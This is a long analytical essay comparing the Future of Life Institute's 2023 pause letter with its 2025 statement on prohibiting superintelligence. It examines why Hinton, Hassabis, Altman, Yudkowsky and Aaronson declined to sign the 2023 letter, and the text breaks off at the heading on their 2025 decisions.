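# AI scientists who stayed off the 2023 pause letter and signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

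## What the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale catastrophe, organised two public appeals to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on building AI that far exceeds human ability, to last until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Many people signed both, but some AI scientists who already feared the technology in 2023 signed only the statement. Among them was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which today's AI runs. Whether these scientists changed their minds depends in part on how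 far the two requests differ.

### The pause letter

A laboratory makes an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program performs well on a large amount of data. People can then use the finished model without repeating the run. The pause letter's signers wanted to stop certain training runs, but they did not ask anyone to withdraw a model already in use.

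The 2023 letter set the limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the letter reached the press. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) described GPT-4 as the most powerful AI system anyone had released, and reported that it had led researchers to expect AI to surpass general human cognitive ability sooner. Under the proposed pause, a laboratory that was behind could therefore still have caught up with OpenAI, but OpenAI could not have trained a more powerful successor.

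The signers asked "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training above that level. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories failed to arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also called for government measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

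The letter gives no way to measure whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly addressed this a few days later, stating that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. It also described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a laboratory can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one by training it on more data. A reader in 2023 could share the letter's aim without knowing exactly which training runs would have to stop.

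### The superintelligence statement

The 2025 text is far shorter. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) puts it at 30 words, alongside a brief preamble. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The ban has no fixed end date.

The scope of the prohibition depends on how superintelligence is defined. The preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which the institute presents as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a 2026 date on the institute's site, defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive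 tasks". TIME reported the organisers' definition as a system that can surpass human performance on all useful tasks. The difference between "most" and "essentially all" could matter a good deal. A ban using the press release's wording would take effect earlier, since it might already cover an AI that beat every human mathematician, programmer and biologist but failed at negotiation or at running a company, which the preamble's definition would exclude.

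The organisers told TIME that they had chosen the more specific target because they thought superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. They also kept the text minimal to attract a wide range of signers. The statement therefore gives signers very few points to disagree with, whereas signing the pause letter meant endorsing a diagnosis (an "out-of-control race"), a deadline and a list of regulations.

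### The two requests side by side

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| When the halt begins | Immediately | No date |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | No fixed term |
| Who must act | All AI laboratories, with governments as the fallback | Nobody named |
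| What ends it | No explicit test for restarting | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public buy-in |
| What may continue | AI development in general, including work on existing systems | No list in the text; the organisers favour controllable AI tools |

The biggest difference is when each halt would have begun to affect anyone. The pause letter would have stopped OpenAI and its nearest rivals at once; in its FAQs the Future of Life Institute spoke of "a very small pool of actors". The statement would stop work at once only if current work already counts as the development of superintelligence. Its readers disagree about that, and its 30 words do not settle the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to cover only actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate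 cause of superintelligence, which would let companies go on building ordinary AI. He added that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so if they are right a reasonable version of the ban would change little in that time. One of those critics, the policy writer Dean Ball, replied to the statement's defenders that he could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised its own statement on AI risk in May 2023, described the pause letter as a call for "a specific policy on a clear time frame" and the 2025 text as a consensus opinion that also calls for action. That seems a fair description of the pause letter's timetable, but less so of its threshold.

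The pause letter called on laboratories first and governments second. The 2025 statement names neither, but governments ordinarily impose prohibitions, and the organisers plainly have this in mind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he wanted to attach so much stigma to the race that the American government "just steps in". Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told TIME that regulation would be necessary for meaningful change. The 2025 statement does not repeat the letter's demand for verification, so its signatories left the question of how to check compliance for later.

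The two texts are closer on duration than the figure of six months suggests. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months and set no maximum, and the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter also contains a more demanding principle, which press coverage of the six months tended to leave out: developers should not build powerful AI systems until "we are confident" that their effects will be good and their risks manageable. That principle has no time limit and anticipates the 2025 statement's condition about safety and control, but the 2023 signers did not make it the test for ending the pause. A laboratory could have waited six months, resumed training and claimed to have honoured the central request, regardless of progress on the safety protocols.

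The pause letter set a length of time for its pause, whereas the 2025 statement would keep its prohibition in place until a condition is met. The statement also requires that both the scientific community and the public be convinced, while the 2023 letter did not specify who "we" were. The statement does not define how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether a poll or a vote would show strong public buy-in.

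The pause letter called for a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models, not "a pause on AI development in general". It also called for research to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent. Within days, the Future of Life Institute repeated that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The 2025 preamble describes "innovative AI tools" favorably, and in the press release Hardin wrote that the signers were calling for controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development".

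News reports have often omitted these limits. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the pause letter as a push for "a six-month halt on AI training", without mentioning the threshold, and Fortune (2023) called it a request for a ban on developing advanced AI systems. The usual labels are also inconsistent. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* called the 2025 prohibition a "pause", while the Future of Life Institute itself used "ban" in the title of its newsletter that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Yet Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, described the prohibition as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

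Both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement leave most AI work alone, so it would be wrong to contrast them as a general stop to AI and a narrow ban. Despite its disclaimer, the pause letter still asked a lot of the companies at the frontier, and thezvi is right that it called for restraint on every further frontier model. A scientist could consistently reject a halt that began immediately at the level of GPT-4 and accept one that begins at superintelligence. Whether any particular scientist reasoned this way has to be judged from what that person said.

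### What a missing signature shows

A name's absence from the online list of signatories shows only that the person did not sign. It doesn't show whether they refused, which means knowing of the request and deciding against it. Some people are absent because nobody asked them.

The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and that the other signers learned of it only when they were asked to sign. A researcher outside that circle may not have known about the letter until it was in the news. Anyone could add their name online after that, so the lack of an invitation is a weaker explanation for not signing later. But a researcher who stayed silent could still have agreed with the letter, been indifferent to it, been cautious about their employer or been too busy.

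At first, a name on the pause letter was weak evidence that the person supported it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that impostors had signed as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute later cleaned up the list and began checking new names before displaying them. Some genuine signers also had reservations about the text. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The signature totals also need to be read with care. In August 2026 the institute's main site showed 31,810 signatures for the pause letter and 134,015 for the superintelligence statement, while the statement's own site had shown 71,390 a month earlier.

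Only a person's own words can establish that they refused to sign. thezvi wrote that he declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed, and that he signed the 2025 statement. He is a commentator, not an AI scientist, but his account gives a decision and a reason, which a list of signatories does not. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers about the 2025 statement and did not expect them to sign. This establishes that he asked them, but his explanation that they are stuck in a race and feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going" is his own inference. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides people concerned with AI safety into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race to it at all. A missing signature cannot place anyone in either camp,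 since a person may oppose the race but dislike the text.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, is the best documented case among the AI scientists who signed only the 2025 statement. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI (Daniel, 2023). He said he had not wanted to criticise the company in public before he quit (Metz, 2023, *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*).

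## March to May 2023: why Geoffrey Hinton did not sign

Hinton's remark about not criticising Google or other companies comes from the New York Times of 1 May 2023, where Cade Metz broke the news of Hinton's resignation. In the same sentence, Metz reported that Hinton had signed neither the pause letter nor a second open letter about AI. Metz did not quote Hinton as linking the two, though it is natural to read the remark as his reason for not signing. When interviewers raised the matter over the next four weeks, Hinton gave a different reason, that a pause was not going to happen.

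### Four weeks of interviews

Hinton began talking about the danger of AI while he still worked at Google. In March, CBS News asked him whether AI could wipe out humanity, and he replied that it was "not inconceivable", according to Deseret News.

Hinton came closest to the pause letter's position in the Times interview. "I don't think they should scale this up more," he said of the AI companies, until they had understood whether they could control it. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he had not signed the letter although he held this view. Hinton also told Metz that the contest between Google and Microsoft would grow into a global race that only global regulation could stop. He doubted that this was possible, because nobody could know whether a company or a country was working on the technology in secret.

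Hinton objected to the article's implication that he had left Google to attack it. The same day, he wrote on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

On 2 May, Hinton told CNN (2023), "I don't think we can stop the progress." He said he had not signed the pause letter "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and that it was very hard to verify whether people were complying. Korn's written version for CNN, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, included his remark about China but not the one about verification. Hinton expanded on verification that day on the radio programme The World. Countries can verify nuclear tests, he said, but with AI research it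 would be "almost impossible to verify that some people are not doing it secretly". He added that people need to develop these systems to find out what the problems are.

In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton said he expected AI to do far more good than harm in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". This made him sound less like someone who wanted a pause but thought it was unachievable. He also repeated his point that if everybody in the United States stopped, China "would just get a big lead".

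On 3 May, Hinton spoke by video at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference, where the magazine's Will Douglas Heaven asked him why people should not just stop developing AI. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* includes a machine transcript of his full answer. Hinton said that for anyone who takes seriously the existential risk (that AI takes control from humanity or ends it), as he now did, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". But he thought it was "completely naive to think that would happen" and saw no way to make it happen. He said that if the United States stopped, the Chinese would not, and that governments would refuse to give AI up if only because they would use it in weapons. Because development would not stop, he concluded, "it's silly to sign petitions saying please stop".

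Campaigners often quote only the opening of this answer. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, has a page titled *DON'T LET AI COMPANIES GAMBLE WITH OUR FUTURE* that quotes the words about stopping being "quite sensible" alongside the superintelligence statement but omits the rest of the answer. Anyone who knew Hinton's view only from that page would think he supported the kind of petition he was declining to sign. Brown reported both parts in a single sentence in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, which shows that the full view takes little space to include.

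Two days later, on 5 May, Hinton made three more statements. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) reported that he shared the signers' fear of an existential threat but disagreed with pausing research, which he called "utterly unrealistic". He wanted people to put a lot of effort and resources into finding out what could be done. In PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), he said that because AI had so many good applications, it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". He also wrote on Twitter that there was "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) presented this tweet as a clarification of his position.

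Hinton addressed the letter most directly on 9 May, in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), when Hari Sreenivasan asked why he had not signed it. "I thought it was completely unrealistic," Hinton said. He said AI was going to be so useful, for reading medical scans, designing better solar cells and predicting floods, that nobody would stop it. He allowed that the letter might have been a good way to attract press coverage, but said a pause "wasn't a sensible thing to ask for". He thought people should ask for more money for work on AI's dangers. He roughly estimated that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI and 1 per cent into the dangers, and thought the split should be more like 50-50.

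Hinton's position had not changed by the end of May. On 28 May, Allyn (2023) reported on NPR in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* that Hinton had refused to sign because the letter did not make sense to him. Allyn played a clip in which Hinton said that the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America.

Hinton's refusal is therefore documented. He knew of the letter, decided not to sign it, and explained why in his own words. His reasons concerned his job, the prospects of a pause, and the good that AI could do. Some are stronger than others, and he did not always keep the last two separate.

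### His job at Google

Hinton's job at Google could well explain why he did not sign in March or April. The letter described AI laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race, so Hinton, a Google vice president, would have been accusing his own employer, among others, by signing it. He told PBS that Google had not prevented him from speaking, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor". He told Sreenivasan that he did not think it honest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests. Yet when Sreenivasan asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really."

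After 1 May, loyalty to Google no longer kept Hinton from signing, and the letter was still open. *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's list of its appeals, marks another letter as closed but still invites signatures for the pause. The number of signatures was also rising while Hinton was giving interviews. Brown's report of the EmTech talk put it at more than 27,000, and Allyn's at more than 30,000. Hinton could have signed that month if loyalty had been his only reason for not signing, but he instead told people why he thought such petitions were a mistake.

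Reuters noted that the signers included researchers at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hinton's case was harder than theirs, since newspapers would have treated his signature as news about Google. His caution is understandable, but it was his own choice and not a condition of working there.

Hinton kept some commercial ties to AI after leaving Google. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the week of his resignation, Brindle disclosed that Hinton was an investor in Radical Ventures, the fund that published it. At EmTech, Heaven mentioned Hinton's investments in companies such as Cohere, which builds large language models. Hinton never linked his holdings to the letter, so the idea that they kept him from signing is pure inference. It is also unlikely, since he spent the month warning on television that the technology might take over.

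### Whether a pause could happen

The best-known part of Hinton's feasibility objection is that if American laboratories stopped, Chinese laboratories would carry on, since AI offers them the same gains in productivity and weapons. China would then take the lead and build the same dangerous systems. This argument has some force against a halt in one country, but the pause letter's signers called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. The argument would not have applied if Chinese laboratories had joined such a pause.

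Even if only American laboratories had paused, China might not have gained much. A Chinese laboratory would have had to match GPT-4 before it could take the lead. Whether it could have done so depended on how far behind it was and how long the Americans waited, and Hinton did not estimate either. His argument is stronger for a longer pause, and the letter asked for at least six months.

A defender of the letter still has to explain how China would come to join and how anyone would know it was keeping its word, so verification matters more to Hinton's case than the attention it received suggests. The China argument counts against a halt by only some countries, but the verification argument counts even against a halt by all of them, because a government that cannot check on its rivals has a reason to cheat, or at least to suspect that they are cheating. Hinton had found a real gap in the letter,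 whose signers had asked for verification without describing a method.

Hinton overstated how hard AI work is to detect. He compared nuclear tests with "AI research", some of which can go unnoticed in almost any office. But the letter was aimed at training runs larger than the one that produced GPT-4, which few organisations could attempt. How easily a country could hide such a run depends on the chips and electricity the run needs, and Hinton gave no figures.

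Hinton also doubted that companies could hold back. He told the EmTech audience that AI had already had "a holiday" for several years from about 2017. Google had developed the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and had done early work on diffusion models, which generate images, but it did not let the public use and abuse them because it feared for its reputation. He said this was possible only because Google was the sole leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had decided to release them, Google "didn't have really much choice". He said you cannot stop Google competing with Microsoft in a capitalist system.

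The example supports Hinton in suggesting that rivals will not restrain themselves one by one, but it leaves open whether they could all be made to stop together. It also concerns the release of models, whereas the letter's signers wanted laboratories to stop training them, and Google kept building models while it held back their release. A company that stops because its competitors must stop too loses nothing to them, and the signers had proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. Hinton would presumably reply with his argument about weapons, that governments want the technology too badly to suspend it. The Prindle Institute (2023), in an essay that drew on his views, also cited the money at stake, which it put at over 400 billion dollars of investment in 2022 alone. These are sensible grounds for pessimism, but they do not justify Hinton's "no way".

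His own remarks about China also seem to conflict. In the CNN interview, he gave China as his reason for not signing, then said it should be possible to get China and the United States to agree on preventing an AI takeover, because everyone would lose if one happened. He repeated this to Heaven, to PBS and to Sreenivasan, each time comparing it to avoiding nuclear war. He did not explain why China would cooperate to prevent a takeover but not in a pause meant to help prevent one. The comparison suggests an answer, since the Cold War superpowers worked together to avoid nuclear war while both kept building weapons. Hinton may have expected countries to keep developing AI but share methods for controlling it, which each would want to use anyway. Such an agreement needs little verification, because no country gains by secretly failing to control its own AI. This would make his position consistent,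 though he never stated it.

### The benefits of AI

Hinton used the benefits of AI in two different arguments. With Sreenivasan and Allyn, he argued that they drive the race, because AI is so useful that somebody will build it whatever anyone signs. Someone who wanted a halt could accept that argument. With the BBC, with PBS and on Twitter, he gave the benefits as a reason to carry on, which is an objection to the pause itself and would stand even if every government were ready to enforce one. In the interview with Brindle he made both arguments, saying of the helpful applications of AI that he "would hate to see them slowed down" and, in his next answer, that it was "completely unrealistic" to expect anyone to slow them.

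The argument from benefits is weaker than it looks as an objection to this particular letter. Most of Hinton's examples were specialised systems that read scans, forecast floods or help to design materials, and a laboratory can build those without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. His better example was the chatbot as an assistant for all sorts of work, because a more powerful general model would presumably make a better assistant. But he never argued that waiting six months for one would do much harm. He told CNN that he had not signed a petition "saying we should stop working on AI", but the letter asked for much less than that. Two of his interviewers also overstated its request. Allyn described the letter as calling for a pause on AI research, and Sreenivasan described it as calling for a pause on the development of artificial intelligence.

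The merits objection is also hard to reconcile with what Hinton said at EmTech. On 3 May he said it might be rational to stop, but on 5 May he said stopping would be a big mistake. His qualifications narrow the gap a little. At EmTech he said only that stopping "might" be sensible for someone who takes the existential risk seriously, and his remark to the BBC was about the shorter term. A person can think that AI will do mostly good for some years and then become extremely dangerous, but the short-term benefits do not settle whether to stop before the danger arrives.

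Another way to reconcile the statements is to distinguish scaling AI up from developing it. Hinton had told Metz that companies should not scale up further before they understood whether they could control the result, and a company can stop training bigger models while still finding uses for existing ones. This is very nearly what the pause letter proposed. If this is what Hinton meant, he doubted that the letter would succeed but had little objection to what it proposed. But he did not draw the distinction himself, and he may not have had a settled position. He told the EmTech audience that he had completely changed his mind in the last few months about how AI compares with the brain, and he told Brindle that media requests were arriving every few minutes.

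Hinton also made a less noticed argument against the pause, that people have to build AI to make it safe because its problems only appear in practice. "I don't think you can leave it to philosophers," he told Sreenivasan; the people developing a superintelligence would need to run "lots of little experiments" on it before it got out of control. The letter allowed experiments on GPT-4 and its equals, which by Hinton's own account nobody yet understood, but it ruled out building the next model to learn from it. In a later retrospective on the letter, the Future of Life Institute took the opposing view that even companies that take safety seriously go on "aggressively experimenting until their experiments become manifestly dangerous", and only then consider a pause. The two sides differ over whether experiments would reveal the danger in time. Hinton was not confident that they would, since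 he thought there might be no way to control such systems.

Hinton's alternative to a pause, an even split of effort between development and safety, is also hard to put into practice. If competition prevents Google from stopping, it should also prevent Google from moving half its effort from development to safety, since Microsoft would gain from that too. But a partial shift towards safety would still help, whereas a pause that only half the laboratories observe may achieve very little. A world that spends 10 per cent on safety is better placed than one that spends 1 per cent, even if some laboratories spend nothing, and governments can contribute money without anyone's consent.

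### Refusing to sign for something desirable

Hinton could say in good faith that a halt might be rational and still decline to ask for one. He called it "silly" to sign petitions for a halt that was not going to happen, which suggests that he saw signing as an attempt to bring one about. On that view, a signer has to consider what signing is likely to achieve. Agreeing with the text would be reason enough to sign only if a signature were simply a statement of what would be good.

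A campaign for a pause could do harm as well as fail. Suppose a pause by every laboratory would be best, no pause would be worse, and a pause by only the most careful laboratories would be worst, because it would leave the work to less careful ones. Someone who ranked the outcomes this way would want a universal pause but would still have good reason not to sign a letter that might persuade only the most careful laboratories. Hinton's complaint that China would "just get a big lead" fits this reasoning, although he never ranked the outcomes himself. A well-known scientist can also command only limited public attention, and Hinton preferred to use his to ask for safety research.

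The reply is that a pause can become more feasible if scientists call for it. A pause is unrealistic partly because each company and government expects the others to carry on, and a public demand from the people who know the technology best can change those expectations. It can also make it politically safer for a politician to act. On this view, a famous scientist who calls a pause hopeless makes it less likely. Hinton could not easily reject the general point, because his own campaign depended on it. He told PBS that he had "gone public" to draw more resources and more creative scientists into the problem, which assumes that a scientist's public words can change what others are willing to do. He could still hold that a pause was so unrealistic that public statements would not make it any more likely.

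The letter seems to have drawn attention, as Hinton had allowed it might, but no moratorium followed. Reuters reported that a committee of European lawmakers had responded to it by asking President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute had organised the letter and had an interest in saying so, and the letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Hinton's own resignation, all within about six months. In a later retrospective, the institute wrote that regulation had made progress but conceded that "the technology has advanced faster". It is unclear whether Hinton's signature would have helped bring about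 a moratorium. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, did sign.

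## March to May 2023: why other researchers stayed off the letter

Like Hinton, several other people who feared advanced AI stayed off the pause letter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought a pause would fail and might do harm. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would have had to stop first, complained that the letter was vague about where to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, wanted far more than a six-month pause. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, found no coherent reason for the pause in its supporters' arguments.

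Some of their objections concern feasibility, or whether a halt would happen and whether anyone could enforce it. Others concern framing: the threshold the drafters chose, the length of the pause, the dangers they described or the remedy itself. The distinction matters for 2025 because a new text can correct a badly chosen threshold but does not by itself make a halt enforceable.

### Who would stop, and who would check

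In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, Mallaby (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that he didn't sign "because a six-month moratorium doesn't help". Hassabis said a pause by the signers alone would be no use, because "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and he asked who would have monitored it. Hinton had raised both problems in his May 2023 interviews, but Hassabis's answer is harder to date. The book came out three years after the letter, so his answer may partly reflect later views.

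The Future of Life Institute had replied to the worry about rivals in its FAQs of 31 March 2023. It wrote that six months was "not long enough" for other countries to catch up. It also believed that the leading laboratories "would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This reply is reasonable for a six-month pause but weaker for a longer one.

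The institute's answer on monitoring was weaker. It pointed to the letter's call for oversight, but governments would have needed time to set that up, and the pause was to begin immediately.

The institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, leading scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for doing others safely. The example shows that researchers can stop and then start again under agreed rules. But most of those researchers worked in universities and didn't risk losing customers to a rival company, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google.

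Hassabis also ran one of the few laboratories that the pause would have covered, whereas Hinton by May could only ask others to stop. A promise from Hassabis and Altman to stop if the others did would have partly answered Hassabis's own question about who would have stopped. He could fairly reply that he had no power to bind China, or even the rest of Google. His commercial interest in carrying on doesn't make his argument wrong, but the conduct of people in his position helped make the pause infeasible.

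### Hassabis's hardware argument

Hassabis went further and said that a pause "could actually have made things worse". He asked Mallaby to imagine a moratorium of ten years, during which "everything else would carry on as normal". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moratorium stops laboratories from training more powerful models, but chip designers keep improving their chips and companies keep building data centres.
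2. The computing power that a given sum of money buys therefore keeps growing.
3. When the moratorium ends, many more people can afford a training run that only a few laboratories could manage before. In Hassabis's example, a programming prodigy in his parents' garage now has a home computer as powerful as a data centre.
4. A few laboratories whose leaders know one another have some hope of cooperating on safety, whereas a large number of strangers have much less.
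5. The race that follows the moratorium is therefore more dangerous than the race before it. The world would be "beholden to random actors".

This is an objection to the remedy itself. Its premise is that the moratorium succeeds, so it would apply even if every country kept its word. Hassabis made it alongside a separate objection about feasibility.

Hassabis's argument is much stronger for a long halt than for a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. In ten years it grows by a factor of 32, so a training run that cost $100 million at the start costs about $3 million at the end. Thousands of companies and universities could pay that, though a teenager in a garage probably could not. In six months it grows by a factor of only about 1.19, and the same run still costs about $84 million. Hassabis used a ten-year example to explain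 why he had not signed a letter about a six-month halt, though in his defence the letter set no maximum.

The assumption that chips would keep improving is plausible but not certain. Laboratories buy many of their chips to train larger models, so a long ban on that training would reduce demand and probably slow investment. But companies would still want better chips to run their existing models, and chipmakers have plenty of other customers. Governments could also restrict the hardware directly. The signers had asked them to track large pools of computing power, and Yudkowsky wanted them to close the computing clusters. Tracking would help as long as a dangerous training run needed a data centre, but it would help little if a home computer were enough, as in Hassabis's example.

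A more serious difficulty is that chips improve with or without a moratorium, so the prodigy gets the same computer either way. But a moratorium would take away ten years in which the large laboratories could have built stronger models, so the prodigy would start almost level with them. That is worse if the leading laboratories would have used those years to learn how to control AI, or could use their stronger models to protect everyone from a reckless newcomer. It is not obviously worse if a model above a certain power is dangerous regardless of who owns a better one. The prodigy's model would then be dangerous either way, and perhaps a little less so after a moratorium, since the laboratories would have discovered and published less about how to train such models.

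The argument also applies without new competitors, as long as hardware sits idle during the pause. After a long pause, the leading laboratories could skip to a model far larger than the one they would have trained next. They would then miss whatever the models in between might have taught them. This effect, too, would matter little after a six-month pause.

Hassabis also doubted that a pause would improve safety. "How is that going to do it?" he asked. The best answer comes from a friend of Aaronson's who signed the letter, an academic AI researcher sceptical of talk of doom. According to Aaronson's blog, the friend and his colleagues had begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but OpenAI made the work obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. But safety researchers do learn more about a model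 if they can finish studying it before its successor arrives, and if a six-month delay makes the next training run only slightly cheaper, even a modest gain in understanding could be worth it.

### The wrong threshold

Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which it did not plan to do "for some time". He also said the letter had left out other things OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues.

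Altman had found a real weakness, because if some of the danger comes from what a company builds on a model it already has, a limit on new training runs doesn't address it. The limit based on computation that the institute had suggested two weeks earlier would help define "more powerful than GPT-4" but would not cover products built on GPT-4. Yet Altman's point naturally implies that a pause should cover more, and he did not say what he would have paused. His remark about GPT-5 also suggests that a six-month pause might not have affected OpenAI much, depending on how long "some time" was.

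A lack of nuance didn't always stop Altman from signing. At the end of May, he and Hassabis both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, observed that its 22 words hardly contained more nuance than the pause letter but got rid of "that contentious pause business altogether". Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the lack of detail because it left their future options open. This is an inference about motive, but it fits Altman's two decisions better than a concern for technical precision does.

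### Too short, or for no clear reason

Yudkowsky's refusal is the best documented of the four because he announced it and explained it immediately. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed. He "refrained from signing" because he thought the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little to solve it.

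Yudkowsky disagreed with the drafters about the danger as well as the length of the pause. They had written about AI becoming "human-competitive", whereas he was worried about what would happen once it was smarter than people. He argued in the essay, which TIME ran on 29 March, that people could not learn from failure and try again, as they do in most of science and engineering, because a failure on the first critical attempt would kill everyone. He saw no plan for getting it right the first time. He also thought that progress in making AI capable was far ahead of progress in making it do what people intend, and that six months would not close the gap. He wanted governments to shut down the development of more powerful AI until researchers knew how to make it do what people intend, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

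The institute told people who found six months inadequate that a pause could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take longer. Yudkowsky had already granted that the pause would be an improvement. He could accept the institute's argument and still not sign, because signing would also have meant endorsing an account of the danger that he thought misleading.

Aaronson, by contrast, did not think extreme caution about AI was absurd, and he could imagine supporting a pause. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he had four questions for the signers before he would join them. He asked whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio and the internet, since people could misuse those too. He asked, "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" He asked how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that waiting had become the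 greater risk. And he asked how people who had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive could suddenly declare it an existential danger.

He thought Yudkowsky's followers could answer all four. They hold that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to people what people are to orangutans. They regard six months as far too short but better than nothing, and would resume only when researchers could explain mathematically why their AI would do no harm. They find GPT-4 terrifying because it is so impressive. Aaronson respected the consistency of this view but did not accept it. He wrote that the story leading from training GPT-5 to everyone's death had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in.

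His question about resuming is the hardest for the letter's defenders, since neither the letter nor the institute's FAQs included an explicit test for ending the pause. His complaint about inconsistency is weaker. It may be fair to some individuals, but people who fear misinformation and people who fear extinction can both want companies to slow down. The institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". It told those who thought talk of human-level AI was hype that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever one called them, and that nobody knew their upper limit.

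Aaronson also said that "one actual major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model" might be enough to change his mind. He and Yudkowsky differ most on this point. Waiting for a tragedy is sensible if AI's first serious failure is bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Yudkowsky expected no such warning, or at least did not think anyone should rely on one.

### Their decisions in 2025

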